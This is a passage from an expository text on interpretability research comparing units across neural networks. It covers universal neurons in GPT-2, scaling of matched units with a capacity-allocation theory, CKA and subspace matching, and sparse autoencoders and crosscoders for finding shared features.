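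If matched units do the same job, their effects on their networks' outputs should agree much more closely than the effects of unmatched units. We can also raise each matched unit's activation on inputs where it is normally low and check whether both networks' outputs move in the same direction.

This test needs comparable outputs, such as the next-token probabilities of two language models with the same tokenizer. A classifier and an image generator don't have directly comparable outputs. Duplicate units can also distort the result. If B's output used the average of $h_1$ and $h_3$, ablating one of them would have only half the effect of ablating $h_1$ in A, even though both networks would be using the feature in the same way. Ablating all the near-duplicates together would fix this.

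The value that replaces a unit's activation also matters. Zero is normal for a ReLU unit that is off, but it may be unusual for a unit with a high average activation, and the network may then fail only because its later layers receive unfamiliar inputs. Replacing the activation with its average disrupts the network less.

### Universal neurons in GPT-2 during training

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) combines the rotated baseline with ablation. The researchers examined five separately trained copies of GPT-2 Small after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps (25%, 50% and 75% of training). They compared one reference model with each of the other four on 5 million tokens, and called a neuron *universal* with respect to another model if its excess correlation was above 0.5. They repeated the analysis with thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6.

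| Training steps | Universal at 0.4 | Universal at 0.5 | Universal at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

At the middle threshold, the share had already reached 83% of its 300,000-step value a quarter of the way through training. The final share, 5.71%, is about 2,100 of the model's 36,864 MLP neurons. The threshold affects the share much more than the checkpoint does, since lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 multiplies the share by more than four.

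More than 80% of the neurons identified as universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, compared with about 6% expected if membership were random. Persistence was highest in the last two layers, at over 90%, and lowest in some of the early-to-middle layers.

This stability makes it unlikely that the matches are accidents of a particular checkpoint. But the checkpoints come from the same training runs, and a neuron's weights at 200,000 steps develop from its weights at 100,000, so finding a match at both checkpoints is weaker evidence than finding it again in a newly trained network.

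The researchers ablated all the universal neurons by setting their outputs to zero. They then measured the change in the model's loss and the KL divergence between its next-token probabilities before and after the ablation. Both were substantial, but they were small when the researchers ablated all the non-universal neurons instead. Ablating universal neurons had a much larger effect in the first layer than in deeper layers.

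Taken literally, the comparison means that GPT-2 Small can lose about 94% of its MLP neurons with little effect on its predictions. That would be a remarkable result, and it needs replication. The paper doesn't describe a control group matched for layer and typical activation, which matters because zeroing a neuron that usually has a large output disturbs the network more, whether or not the neuron has a match in another network.

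In this experiment, the researchers ablated neurons within each network but, unlike in the paired test, didn't compare the effects of individual partners. Their results suggest that universal neurons are important as a group, but two matched neurons could both be important and still push the predictions in different directions.

### When a search finds few matches

All these tests guard against false matches, but a search can also miss real ones. Dravid and colleagues found an example when they matched diffusion models to DINOv3, a successor to the image model DINOv2. Larger DINOv2 models had more matches, as in the other families, but the number didn't rise consistently with size for DINOv3.

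DINOv3's training adds a constraint that encourages its intermediate representations to keep some of the statistics they had earlier in training. Dravid and colleagues suggest that the constraint changes how features are organised among the units. They didn't train the same model with and without the constraint to test this, so another difference between the two DINO versions could be responsible.

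The case is a reason not to treat the number of matches as a measure of how much two networks have in common. A low count might mean that one model lacks the other's features, or that it has them but spreads each one over many units. It could also result from misaligned positions.

We can check for mistakes by matching a network to a copy of itself with the units in a different order. Every unit should match its copy, apart from exact duplicates and units that never vary. The successful DINOv2 search is also some reassurance, since it used the same procedure on a related model. To check for features spread across many units, we could fit a linear map between the two models and test it on held-out images. If the map predicts DINOv3's activations well even though few units match, the features are probably there but don't line up with single units.

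## How many units match, and why most do not

Even when two language models have the same architecture and training data and differ only in their random seeds, most units in one have no good match in the other. Gurnee and colleagues chose this case because a new seed is about the smallest possible change to a training run, so the share of units that match between seeds is a rough upper limit on the share that would match after larger changes.

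### GPT-2 models that differ only in their seed

"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" compared the neurons of one GPT-2 model with those of four others trained independently. It measured each neuron's excess correlation with each of the four, which is its best correlation with any neuron in the other model minus its best correlation when that model's layers are randomly rotated. It called a neuron universal if the average of these four values was above 0.5, while noting that no threshold is principled. It repeated the experiment with Pythia-160M.

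| Model | MLP neurons | Share that is universal | Number of universal neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 36,864 | 4.16% | about 1,530 |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 1.26% | about 460 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 98,304 | 1.27% | 1,253 |

(The paper prints 1.23% for GPT-2 Medium, but 1,253 out of 98,304 is 1.27%.)

A neuron with a close match in one copy usually had a close match in all of them. Among universal neurons, the best correlation was on average only 0.105 higher in the most similar copy than in the least similar one. The matches are therefore unlikely to be accidents of a particular pair of models.

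The effect of size is less clear from these numbers. GPT-2 Medium has a smaller share of universal neurons than GPT-2 Small, but about the same share as Pythia-160M, which is the same size as GPT-2 Small. Gurnee and colleagues suggested that universal neurons might become rarer in larger models and left the question open.

They also took the low shares as evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit of analysis for most of what a network does. The ablations in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* complicate that conclusion a little, because removing only the universal neurons, a small share of the total, significantly increased the model's loss.

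### The kinds of unit that recur

Universal neurons have large negative biases, so they are off most of the time, but they occasionally activate very strongly. A neuron that detects one uncommon feature would behave this way. Before the nonlinearity, the activations of other neurons mostly follow a bell curve, as we would expect from a sum of many small, unrelated contributions.

Universal neurons also tend to have large weights. Training penalised large weights, so these neurons are probably useful enough to justify the cost.

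To find out what the neurons respond to, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test labels every token yes or no, for example according to whether it contains a digit. If a fraction $\beta$ of tokens get a yes, the score for a neuron with activation $v$ is

$$1-\frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v\mid\text{no})+\beta\,\sigma^2(v\mid\text{yes})}{\sigma^2(v)}.$$

This is the share of the neuron's variance that the label explains. Suppose 1% of tokens contain a digit, and a neuron's activation averages 3 on those tokens and 0 on the others, with variances of 0.1 and 0.01 respectively. The total variance is 0.1, of which 0.0109 is within the two groups, so the label explains 89%.

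The neurons fell into a few families:

- **Unigram neurons** respond to one word or part of a word. They were the most common kind and mostly occur in the first two layers. Some respond to a letter of the alphabet, and then more weakly to tokens that begin with it. Universal neurons of this type exist for 18 of the 26 letters.
- **Previous-token neurons** respond to the token before the current one, such as a comma. They are most common in layers 4 to 6.
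- **Position neurons** respond to how far into the text a token is, whatever the token is.
- **Syntax neurons** respond to negation, plurals or verb forms.
- **Semantic neurons** respond to a topic or context. Three of them respond most strongly to places in Canada, Japan and Latin America.

Many of these neurons have near-duplicates in the same model. GPT-2 Medium, for example, has 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text. Very few of the duplicates have nearly identical weights, so they may agree on common inputs and differ on rare ones. Alternatively, each may compute the same feature with its own errors, which would partly cancel when later layers combine them. Duplicates make the number of matches depend on the matching criterion. An excess-correlation threshold can include all 105 neurons, while mutual nearest neighbours at K = 1 may leave many of them out.

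### Units that recur by what they do

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for recurring patterns in the neurons' outgoing weights, which determine the neurons' effects. A language model computes each token's score by multiplying its final vector by a table with one row per token. Multiplying a neuron's outgoing weights by the same table therefore shows approximately which tokens the neuron promotes.

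*Prediction neurons* raise the scores of a related set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and *suppression neurons* lower the scores of such a set. In all five copies of GPT-2 Medium, prediction neurons become more common from about halfway through the network, but suppression neurons outnumber them near the end. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters have largely the same pattern. Oddly, suppression neurons activate much more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues think these neurons activate when such a token is plausible but uncertain, and help correct an overconfident prediction.

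A few neurons affect the prediction without promoting any tokens in particular. One in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium has very large outgoing weights, but they point in a direction that barely affects any token's score. The model rescales its final vector to a standard size before computing the scores, so a large output in this direction shrinks everything else in the vector. For example, if two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, and halving the scores changes the probabilities to 0.73 and 0.27. The neuron therefore makes the model less certain without changing its ranking of the tokens much. Fixing the neuron's activation at higher values made the predictions more uncertain, as expected.

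This evidence of recurrence differs from a matched pair, because two networks can each have a neuron that controls uncertainty even if the two neurons' activations correlate poorly.

### From 40,000 units to 2 million

Dravid and colleagues (2026) addressed the question the GPT-2 work left open. They compared pairs of language models of similar size, from roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters, and pairs of vision models from 80 million to 5 billion. The models in each pair came from different families, so they differed in much more than their random seeds.

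They fitted the number of matches $R$ as a power of the number of neurons $N$:

$$R=cN^{\alpha}.$$

The exponent $\alpha$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7 for both language and vision. An exponent below 1 means that larger networks have more matched units but a smaller share of them. The language models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, a factor of 50:

| Exponent | Number of matches grows by a factor of | Share of matched units falls to |
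|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 14% of its earlier value |
| 0.6 | 10.5 | 21% |
| 0.7 | 15.5 | 31% |

For example, if a network of 40,000 neurons had 1,000 matches (2.5%), a network of 2 million would have about 10,500 (0.5%) at an exponent of 0.6.

The growth also appeared under a stricter definition, which required a unit in one model to match units in two other families. It did not appear in the null tests with untrained networks or shuffled positions. The matched units were spread over many layers, with no consistent pattern as models grew, so no single part of the network explains the trend.

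The fits look very good, with $R^2$ around 0.99, but each curve has only three to six points. Four of the ten curves have three, and a straight line on logarithmic axes can easily come close to three rising points because it has two adjustable numbers. In vision, the larger diffusion models also come from different families than the smaller ones, so size isn't the only thing that changes along those curves. The similar exponents across the ten curves are better evidence than any single fit, but many of the curves share models, so the ten results aren't all independent.

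### A theory of limited capacity

Dravid and colleagues explain the exponent with a model in which features compete for clean units. They rank the features by importance, meaning how much each one helps to reduce the network's loss, and assume that importance falls as a power of rank:

$$w_r=Cr^{-\beta},\qquad \beta>1.$$

Here $\beta$ is the rate at which importance falls. The *isolation* $s_r$ of a feature is the variance in its best unit due to that feature, divided by the variance due to everything else.

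The network benefits from isolating a feature, but with diminishing returns. Suppose the feature has variance 1 and the unit adds noise of variance $1/s$. If both are normally distributed, the best estimate of the feature from the unit has an error variance of $1/(1+s)$, so the unit reduces uncertainty about the feature by $\tfrac12\log(1+s)$. Raising $s$ from 0 to 1 gains 0.35 nats, while raising it from 9 to 10 gains only 0.05.

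Isolation is also limited. The total variance of the activations grows in proportion to the number of units, and each unit has some noise that never goes away, so the isolation scores can add up to at most $\kappa N$ for some constant $\kappa$. The network therefore has to solve

$$\max_{s_r\ge0}\sum_r w_r\log(1+s_r)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_r s_r\le\kappa N.$$

At the best allocation, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every feature that has any. Otherwise the network could gain by moving some from one feature to another. The derivative of the benefit is therefore a constant, $\lambda$:

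$$\frac{Cr^{-\beta}}{1+s_r}=\lambda.$$

Let $r_0$ be the rank at which isolation reaches zero. Then $\lambda=Cr_0^{-\beta}$, and every more important feature has

$$s_r=\left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta}-1.$$

To find $r_0$, treat the ranks as continuous, add up the isolation and set the total equal to the budget:

$$\int_1^{r_0}\bigl(r_0^{\beta}\,r^{-\beta}-1\bigr)\,dr=\frac{r_0^{\beta}-\beta r_0}{\beta-1}+1=\kappa N.$$

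For a large network, the $r_0^\beta$ term dominates, so $r_0$ grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. If a feature needs an isolation of at least $\tau$ to produce a match, the number of matches is about

$$r_0(1+\tau)^{-1/\beta},$$

which also grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. The threshold $\tau$ changes the number of matches but not the exponent. This fits the finding that a larger K produced more pairs but similar growth.

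With $\beta=2$ and $\kappa=1$, the budget equation becomes $N=(r_0-1)^2$, which makes it easy to work out an example:

| Feature's rank | Isolation with 10,000 units | Isolation with 1 million units |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 101 | 10,019 |
| 50 | 3.1 | 400 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 99 |
| 500 | 0 | 3.0 |

If a match requires an isolation of at least 3, the smaller network has about 50 matches and the larger one about 500. The larger network has 100 times as many units but only ten times as many matches, because most of its extra capacity goes to features that were already well isolated. All the other features remain mixed together in shared units.

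### From isolation to correlation

Isolation also determines how well two units correlate in this model. Suppose both networks have a unit for the same feature $z$, and scale the units so that their activations are $z+\epsilon$ and $z+\epsilon'$. If $z$ has variance 1, the two interference terms have variances $1/s$ and $1/s'$. Dravid and colleagues assume that each network mixes in unrelated features in its own way, so $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon'$ are uncorrelated with each other and with $z$. The covariance of the two units is then 1, and their correlation is

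$$\rho=\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+1/s)(1+1/s')}}.$$

If both units have the same isolation, this simplifies to $s/(1+s)$:

| Isolation in both units | Share of each unit's variance due to the shared feature | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.9 |

One clean unit is not enough. If the isolation is 9 in one network and 1 in the other, the correlation is 0.67.

According to this account, most units fail to match because they mix features in a way that is specific to their network. Both networks could still contain the same features.

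### Assumptions behind the exponent

The most important assumption is that feature importance follows a power law. Nobody has measured $\beta$ in these models. An observed exponent of 0.5 implies a $\beta$ of 2, and 0.7 implies about 1.4, but these values are inferred from the counts, so the counts can't also confirm them. If importance instead fell exponentially with rank, the same derivation would give a count that grows only as the logarithm of $N$.

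The result also assumes that there is no limit to how clean a unit can become. The model limits the average variance per unit, but it lets one unit have an enormous variance. In the example with $\beta=2$, about half of the budget goes to the most important feature. If isolation were capped at 15, the network could no longer give so much of the budget to its top features, and $r_0$ would be about $N/6$. With the same threshold of 3, there would be about 830 matches for 10,000 units and 83,000 for 1 million, so the number of matches would grow in proportion to $N$ instead of as a power of $N$ with an exponent below 1.

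It's also unclear why a network would benefit from representing a feature in a single unit. The next layer takes weighted sums of all the units, so it can often recover a feature that is spread over twenty of them. The model includes only how well one unit represents a feature, which builds in a preference for clean units.

Applying the theory to matching requires assuming that both networks rank features in roughly the same way, which is plausible if they learned from similar data, and that there are always more features than units. The model also assumes that training finds the best allocation. Dravid and colleagues say that these patterns still need to be derived from how training actually works.

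They tested the theory on synthetic networks of 1,024 to 131,072 units, using values of $\beta$ from 1.5 to 3. Mutual nearest neighbours recovered exponents close to $1/\beta$. However, they gave the synthetic features the isolation scores that the theory predicts, so the simulation tests the matching procedure but can't show that trained networks allocate their capacity this way. The test may also be an easy one, because they assigned synthetic units only to features with positive isolation, whose number already grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. If there were no other units, a procedure that matched any fixed share of the units would have given the right exponent.

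### Do matched units become more selective?

The theory also predicts that as a network grows, its matched units become cleaner on average, while the rest remain mixed. Dravid and colleagues call this the *Neuron Polarization Effect*. In the example with $\beta=2$, the average isolation of matched features grows roughly as the square root of $N$. Isolation can't be measured directly in a real network because nobody has a list of its features, so the team used different substitutes for language and vision.

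For language models, they compared each neuron's outgoing weights with the vector for every token in the vocabulary, much as Gurnee and colleagues had done, and calculated the *excess kurtosis* of the similarities. Excess kurtosis is 0 for a bell curve and high if a few values lie far from the rest. For example, if the similarities for 999 in 1,000 tokens follow a bell curve and the remaining one lies ten standard deviations from the mean, the excess kurtosis is about 8. A high value means the neuron mainly affects a few tokens.

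In Pythia, the average rose with model size for matched neurons, but fell and stayed near zero for unmatched neurons. OPT and Qwen-2.5 had similar trends.

This measure describes what a neuron promotes, which can differ from what it responds to. A neuron could respond to several unrelated contexts and promote the same few tokens in all of them. A neuron could also have a clear function and still score low, like the neuron that controls GPT-2's uncertainty or an early neuron whose output mainly affects later layers. Averaging over all layers could also distort the comparison, since neurons that promote particular tokens are more common late in the network.

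GPT-5.4 judged whether each neuron in the vision models was monosemantic, meaning that it responds to one visual feature, using the 20 images that activated the neuron most and maps of where it responded. The test covered five sets of 100 matched neurons and five sets of 100 unmatched ones at each model size. As OpenCLIP grew, the share of neurons judged monosemantic rose among matched units and fell among unmatched ones. DINOv2 and the diffusion models showed the same pattern.

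To test the judge, GPT-5.4 was shown a neuron's top 20 images and asked which of ten new images would activate the neuron. Half of the ten came from the neuron's next-highest activations and half from its lower ones. GPT-5.4 was right 79% of the time, against 50% for guessing. It can therefore often work out what a neuron responds to, but the test doesn't validate its yes-or-no verdicts on whether a neuron is monosemantic.

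Both matched and unmatched neurons received fewer monosemantic verdicts when the judge saw more images, although the gap between the two groups stayed about the same. The verdict also depends on the chosen level of detail. A neuron that responds to cats and dogs is monosemantic only if "mammal" counts as one feature. Dravid and colleagues therefore treat both measures as evidence of relative trends, not as a count of monosemantic units.

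### Larger models share more specialised units

If larger networks can isolate less important features, more of their matched units should represent features that are useful only in particular kinds of text. Dravid and colleagues collected the 20 passages that most activated each matched neuron and recorded where each came from. They then gave each category of text a score by dividing its share of these passages by its share of all the text. Code made up about 12% of the text, so if 24% of the passages were code, its score would be 2.

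In both Pythia and Qwen-2.5, the scores for code and mathematics rose with model size. Randomly chosen unmatched neurons showed no such trend. All the Pythia models trained on the same mixture and amount of text, so the rise in that family can't be explained by larger models having seen more code.

The JavaScript neuron from the earlier filtering test is an example of this specialisation. It selected JavaScript functions far more accurately than an unmatched neuron did. Training GPT-2 on its selection rather than on the true labels changed perplexity only slightly, well within the variation between training runs.

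But this test covers only one matched neuron. Dravid and colleagues first used a language model to label neurons from the passages that activated them, then picked the matched neuron with the strongest activations among those labelled as JavaScript. They chose the unmatched neuron from the same layer by the same rule. They made both choices before looking at the code collection, so they didn't tune them to the test. To find out how often matched neurons are this selective, someone would have to repeat the test with many neurons and other programming languages.

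### Starting from interpretability

These studies find matched units first and then test whether they are interpretable. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, instead ask when a network should give each underlying variable in its data its own unit. If two networks both do this for the same variables, their units should match.

They prove that it happens under rather strict conditions. There must be exactly as many units as variables, the variables and activations can't be negative, and the network must keep its activations small while their variance stays fixed.

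A two-variable example shows why these conditions favour separate units. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be independent and exponentially distributed, each with mean 1 and variance 1. Here are three possible units with a variance of 1, where the cost is the average squared activation:

| Unit | Mean | Cost | Can it be negative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | 1 | 2 | No |
| $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ | 1.41 | 3 | No |
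| $(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt2$ | 0 | 1 | Yes |

The third unit has the lowest penalty, but a ReLU network can't use it because its output is sometimes negative. Of the other two, the unit that represents a single variable has the lower penalty. The penalty therefore favors separating variables, whereas the theory of limited capacity assumes that single-variable units are valuable.

In simulations, networks with a ReLU output learned separate units, though slowly, while networks without one kept mixing the variables. Separation was much worse when the variables could be negative. Zhou and Klindt prove that when a network has fewer units than there are variables needed to predict the labels, the best representation is generally not even a linear function of the variables. Dravid and colleagues assume that real networks have more features than units, so the theorem about separate units doesn't directly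 apply to the networks they describe.

Zhou and Klindt then tested whether more interpretable units have closer matches. They scored interpretability with an automatic measure, the *Mechanistic Interpretability Score*, and measured each unit's match by its highest absolute correlation with any unit in the other system. In four image models (VGG-19, ResNet-50, a vision transformer and DINOv2), the two scores were positively related in all 12 directed comparisons. The relationship was weaker but still positive among GPT-2, Pythia-70M and TinyLlama, which they tested on 100,000 common single words. Single words can't activate a unit that depends on context, such as a previous-token neuron, so this test leaves out much of what a language model represents.

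They made the same comparison between two macaque monkeys, using recordings from a brain area involved in recognising objects while the animals viewed 3,200 images:

| Neurons scored | Candidate partners | Correlation between interpretability and best match | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 in Tito | 58 in Chabo | 0.158 | 0.099 |
| 58 in Chabo | 110 in Tito | 0.135 | 0.312 |

Both correlations are positive, but neither is statistically significant at the 0.05 level. Even if they are real, interpretability would explain only about 2% of the variation in how well neurons match. The comparison is also between two brains, so it doesn't show that interpretable units in artificial networks have counterparts in the cortex.

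Noise could produce some of this relationship. If a neuron's recorded responses are unreliable, it will seem less interpretable and correlate less with every other neuron. The matching score is also permissive, because it counts negative correlations and doesn't require the two units to be each other's best match. Zhou and Klindt call the results consistent with their theory but urge caution because real networks and brains are far from its idealised conditions.

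## Matching subspaces and learned features instead of neurons

Suppose two networks represent the same two features, $f$ and $g$, which are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. Network A gives each feature its own unit, while network B spreads both features over two units:

$$a_1=f,\quad a_2=g,\qquad b_1=0.8f+0.6g,\quad b_2=-0.6f+0.8g.$$

The best correlation for either unit in A is 0.8, so no pair of units matches perfectly. But B contains both features in full, and a linear map recovers them:

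$$f=0.8b_1-0.6b_2,\qquad g=0.6b_1+0.8b_2.$$

With two features, a search would still find these pairs. If each of B's units mixed twenty features equally, the correlations would fall to about 0.22 and the pairs would be hard to tell from noise. To find out what such networks share, researchers have to compare something other than individual units, such as whole layers, small groups of units, or features that another model has learned from the activations.

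### Comparing whole layers

*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) finds a weighted sum of A's units and a weighted sum of B's units that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds another such pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until it has as many pairs as the smaller layer has dimensions. In the example, both correlations are 1. A common summary is the average of the squared correlations.

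This measure fails when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, because a linear map can then usually fit even unrelated layers exactly. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proves that every measure that is unchanged by invertible linear maps has this problem.

They proposed *centred kernel alignment* (CKA) instead. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two layers' activations, with one row per input and one column per unit, and subtract each column's average. For the simplest version,

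$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. There are two ways to compute the numerator. One is to tabulate how similar each network makes every pair of inputs, then multiply the two tables entry by entry and add up the products. The other is to add up the squared products between every unit in one layer and every unit in the other.

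The second way shows why a high score doesn't identify any units. For networks A and B, the squared covariances are 0.64, 0.36, 0.36 and 0.64, which add up to 2. If B were A with its units swapped, they would be 0, 1, 1 and 0, which also add up to 2. CKA is 1 in both cases, but units have perfect matches only when B is a swapped copy of A.

CKA also gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary more. For example, suppose network C has units $10f$ and $g$, and network D has units $10f$ and $h$, where $h$ is unrelated to $f$ and $g$.

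| Networks | Shared features | CCA (average squared correlation) | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Both | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | Both | 1 | 0.71 |
| C and D | One of two | 0.5 | 0.9999 |

C and D get a nearly perfect CKA score even though half of their features differ. Kornblith and colleagues consider it an advantage that CKA emphasises the large directions, because these are consistent between training runs and determine most of the distance between inputs. CCA would give C and D the same score as two networks that shared only their smallest directions.

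In their experiments, CKA identified which layers correspond in networks trained from different random starts, where the earlier measures failed. Wider networks had more similar representations. Early layers were similar even in networks trained on different datasets, but later layers were not. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, calls CKA one of the most widely used measures of its kind. CKA is a good way to compare layers, but finding which features two layers share requires a different method.

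### Small groups of units

Small groups of units could correspond across networks, at a scale between single units and whole layers. In the example, $\{a_1,a_2\}$ and $\{b_1,b_2\}$ span the same subspace, so the next layer can get the same information from either group.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, made this idea precise. Let $z_u$ be the list of unit $u$'s activations over all the inputs. A group $X$ in one network matches a group $Y$ in the other, with tolerance $\epsilon$, if

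$$\mathrm{dist}\bigl(z_x,\mathrm{span}(z_Y)\bigr)\le\epsilon\|z_x\|\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{dist}\bigl(z_y,\mathrm{span}(z_X)\bigr)\le\epsilon\|z_y\|$$

for every $x$ in $X$ and every $y$ in $Y$. In words, each group must predict every unit in the other group closely enough. At $\epsilon=0.5$, the squared error can be at most 25% of the unit's squared size.

The union of two matches is also a match, so there is a single largest one, the *maximum match*. To find it, the algorithm starts with all the units, removes any that the other network's remaining units can't predict, and repeats this until nothing changes. A *simple match* is one that isn't a union of smaller matches.

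For example, suppose each network has two more units: $a_3=p$ and $a_4=q$ in A, and $b_3=p$ and $b_4=r$ in B, where $p$, $q$ and $r$ are new, unrelated features. At a tolerance of 0.5, the two simple matches are $a_3$ with $b_3$ and $\{a_1,a_2\}$ with $\{b_1,b_2\}$. The maximum match contains six of the eight units, so the similarity is 0.75. At a tolerance of 0.6, $a_1$ and $b_1$ would match by themselves, so the size of the groups depends on the tolerance.

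Wang and colleagues applied this to VGG and ResNet image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using five networks per experiment that differed only in their random initialization. In most convolutional layers, the maximum match contained very few units, and in deep networks almost none. Layers near the input and output had larger maximum matches, which the researchers attribute to the networks receiving the same images and having to produce the same answers. Even those layers had few small simple matches, so their maximum matches mostly didn't divide into small groups of units.

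This result is more pessimistic than that of Li and colleagues, who could predict many early units from a few units in another network. The definition may be partly responsible, because it requires prediction in both directions and one bad unit can eliminate others. Suppose $b_2$ also contains an unrelated feature with variance 1. Then $b_1$ and $b_2$ can no longer predict $a_2$ within a tolerance of 0.5, so the algorithm removes $a_2$. Without $a_2$, network A can't predict $b_1$ or $b_2$, so the algorithm removes them too, and finally $a_1$. All four units are removed, although $a_1$ and $a_2$ together predict $b_1$ perfectly.

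Wang and colleagues acknowledge that subspace matching might be the wrong measure. It also applies the same relative error limit to every unit, however little the unit varies, so it can give a low score to layers that CKA rates as similar.

### Learning the features first

Another approach is to look for the features inside each network before comparing networks. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite a vector of activations $a$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

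$$s=\mathrm{ReLU}(W a+c),\qquad \hat a=\sum_i s_i d_i+c'.$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $s_i$ is how active that feature is. A common training objective is

$$\min\;\|a-\hat a\|^2+\lambda\sum_i s_i\|d_i\|.$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises total activity, which encourages the SAE to use few features for each input. The dictionary usually has many more features than the layer has units, so that features in superposition can each have their own direction.

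The example shows how this can separate mixed units. Suppose now that $f$ and $g$ are never negative and are rarely present together. When only $f$ is present, with strength 1, network B's activations are $(0.8,-0.6)$. An SAE with a direction along this vector can represent them with one feature, for a penalty of 1. If its directions followed the units' axes, it would need two features, for a penalty of $0.8+0.6=1.4$. The penalty therefore favours the direction for $f$ over those of the individual units.

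Researchers can then train an SAE on each network, run both networks on the same inputs, and correlate the SAE features instead of the neurons. All the earlier pairing rules still apply. In the example, the SAEs for A and B would both recover $f$, and the two copies would have a correlation of 1.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, Lan and colleagues paired SAE features from different language models by the correlation of their activations, then compared how the paired features' directions were arranged in each model. The second step uses different information from the first. If the pairs were due to chance, we wouldn't expect features that are close together in one model to have partners that are close together in the other. The arrangements were more similar for these pairs than for random ones. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* cites the work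 as a way around the difficulty of comparing neurons that respond to several things.

But this doesn't establish that every feature has a counterpart. The features can have a similar overall arrangement even if many pairs are badly matched, just as two networks can have a high CKA score even if their individual units don't match.

### One dictionary for several models

Instead of training two dictionaries and matching them afterwards, we can train one dictionary on both models. In 2024, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the *crosscoder*, which does this by giving every feature one activation and a separate direction in each model. If $a^A$ and $a^B$ are two models' activations for the same input, then

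$$s=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^Aa^A+W^Ba^B+c),\qquad \hat a^m=\sum_i s_i d_i^m+c^m,$$

where $m$ is A or B. Training minimises

$$\sum_m\|a^m-\hat a^m\|^2+\lambda\sum_i s_i\bigl(\|d_i^A\|+\|d_i^B\|\bigr).$$

The lengths of the directions show whether a feature is shared. If $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$ have similar lengths, the feature helps reconstruct both models. If one length is close to zero, the feature seems to be exclusive to the other model. Lindsey and colleagues compared a model with its fine-tuned version and found one cluster of shared features and two smaller clusters, each containing features exclusive to one of the models.

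A crosscoder computes each activation from both models together, so a feature can be active because of only one of them. The *universal SAE*, introduced by Thasarathan and colleagues in 2025, is stricter. It has a separate encoder for each model. At each training step, it encodes the activations of one randomly chosen model $i$ and uses the result to reconstruct all the models:

$$\min\;\sum_j\|a^j-D^j s^{(i)}\|^2,\qquad s^{(i)}=\text{encoder}_i(a^i),$$

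where $D^j$ holds the feature directions for model $j$. The encoder keeps only a limited number of active features.

Here a feature counts as shared if it activates on the same images whichever model's activations we encode. Thasarathan and colleagues trained a universal sparse autoencoder (SAE) on three vision models and found that many features were active across all three, including object parts and simple properties such as colours.

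A universal SAE encodes one model's activations and reconstructs another's, which is a translation without a residual. A feature that exists in only one model is therefore useful in only part of the training, so the dictionary will tend to favour features that all the models have. This makes a universal SAE suitable for finding common features, but less suitable for finding those peculiar to one model.

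### Different seeds, different features

The main objection to all these methods is that the added model also depends on a random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with different seeds on the same activations. For SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on an MLP in the language model Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features were shared between seeds. The problem occurred in several models and types of SAE, but it was less severe for SAEs trained with the activity penalty above than for SAEs that keep a fixed number of features active.

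So if an SAE feature has no match in another network, the feature may still exist there, because the other SAE might have divided it up differently. For example, one SAE might have a single feature for punctuation where another has separate features for commas and full stops. Both dictionaries cover the same subspace, but their features don't pair one to one, which is the same problem that made neurons hard to match.

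Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to decompose activations, not a complete list of the features a network uses. That seems right, but SAEs can still be useful for comparing networks if we know how much SAEs trained on the same network differ. We can measure this by training two SAEs on each network and counting the features they share. If SAEs on the same network share 30% of their features and SAEs on two different networks share 24%, the networks may be much more alike than we would conclude from the 24% alone.

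Another response is to make the dictionaries more stable. Archetypal SAEs, introduced by Fel and colleagues in 2025 for vision models, build each feature direction from a weighted average of real activations, which limits how much the directions can change between runs. However, a stable method can make the same mistake every time, so stability alone doesn't show that the features are right.

### Features that only look exclusive

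A crosscoder avoids the need to match two dictionaries, but its training objective can make two models appear to differ where they don't. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder and colleagues identified two ways this happens.

In *complete shrinkage*, the penalty removes a feature from the model in which it is weaker. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in model A and 0.2 in model B. If the crosscoder reconstructs it in B with strength $r$, the cost for that model is

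$$(0.2-r)^2+\lambda r,$$

which is lowest at $r=0.2-\lambda/2$, or at zero if that is negative. With $\lambda=0.4$, the crosscoder sets the feature to zero in B and to 0.8 in A. The feature then looks exclusive to A, even though B has it too.

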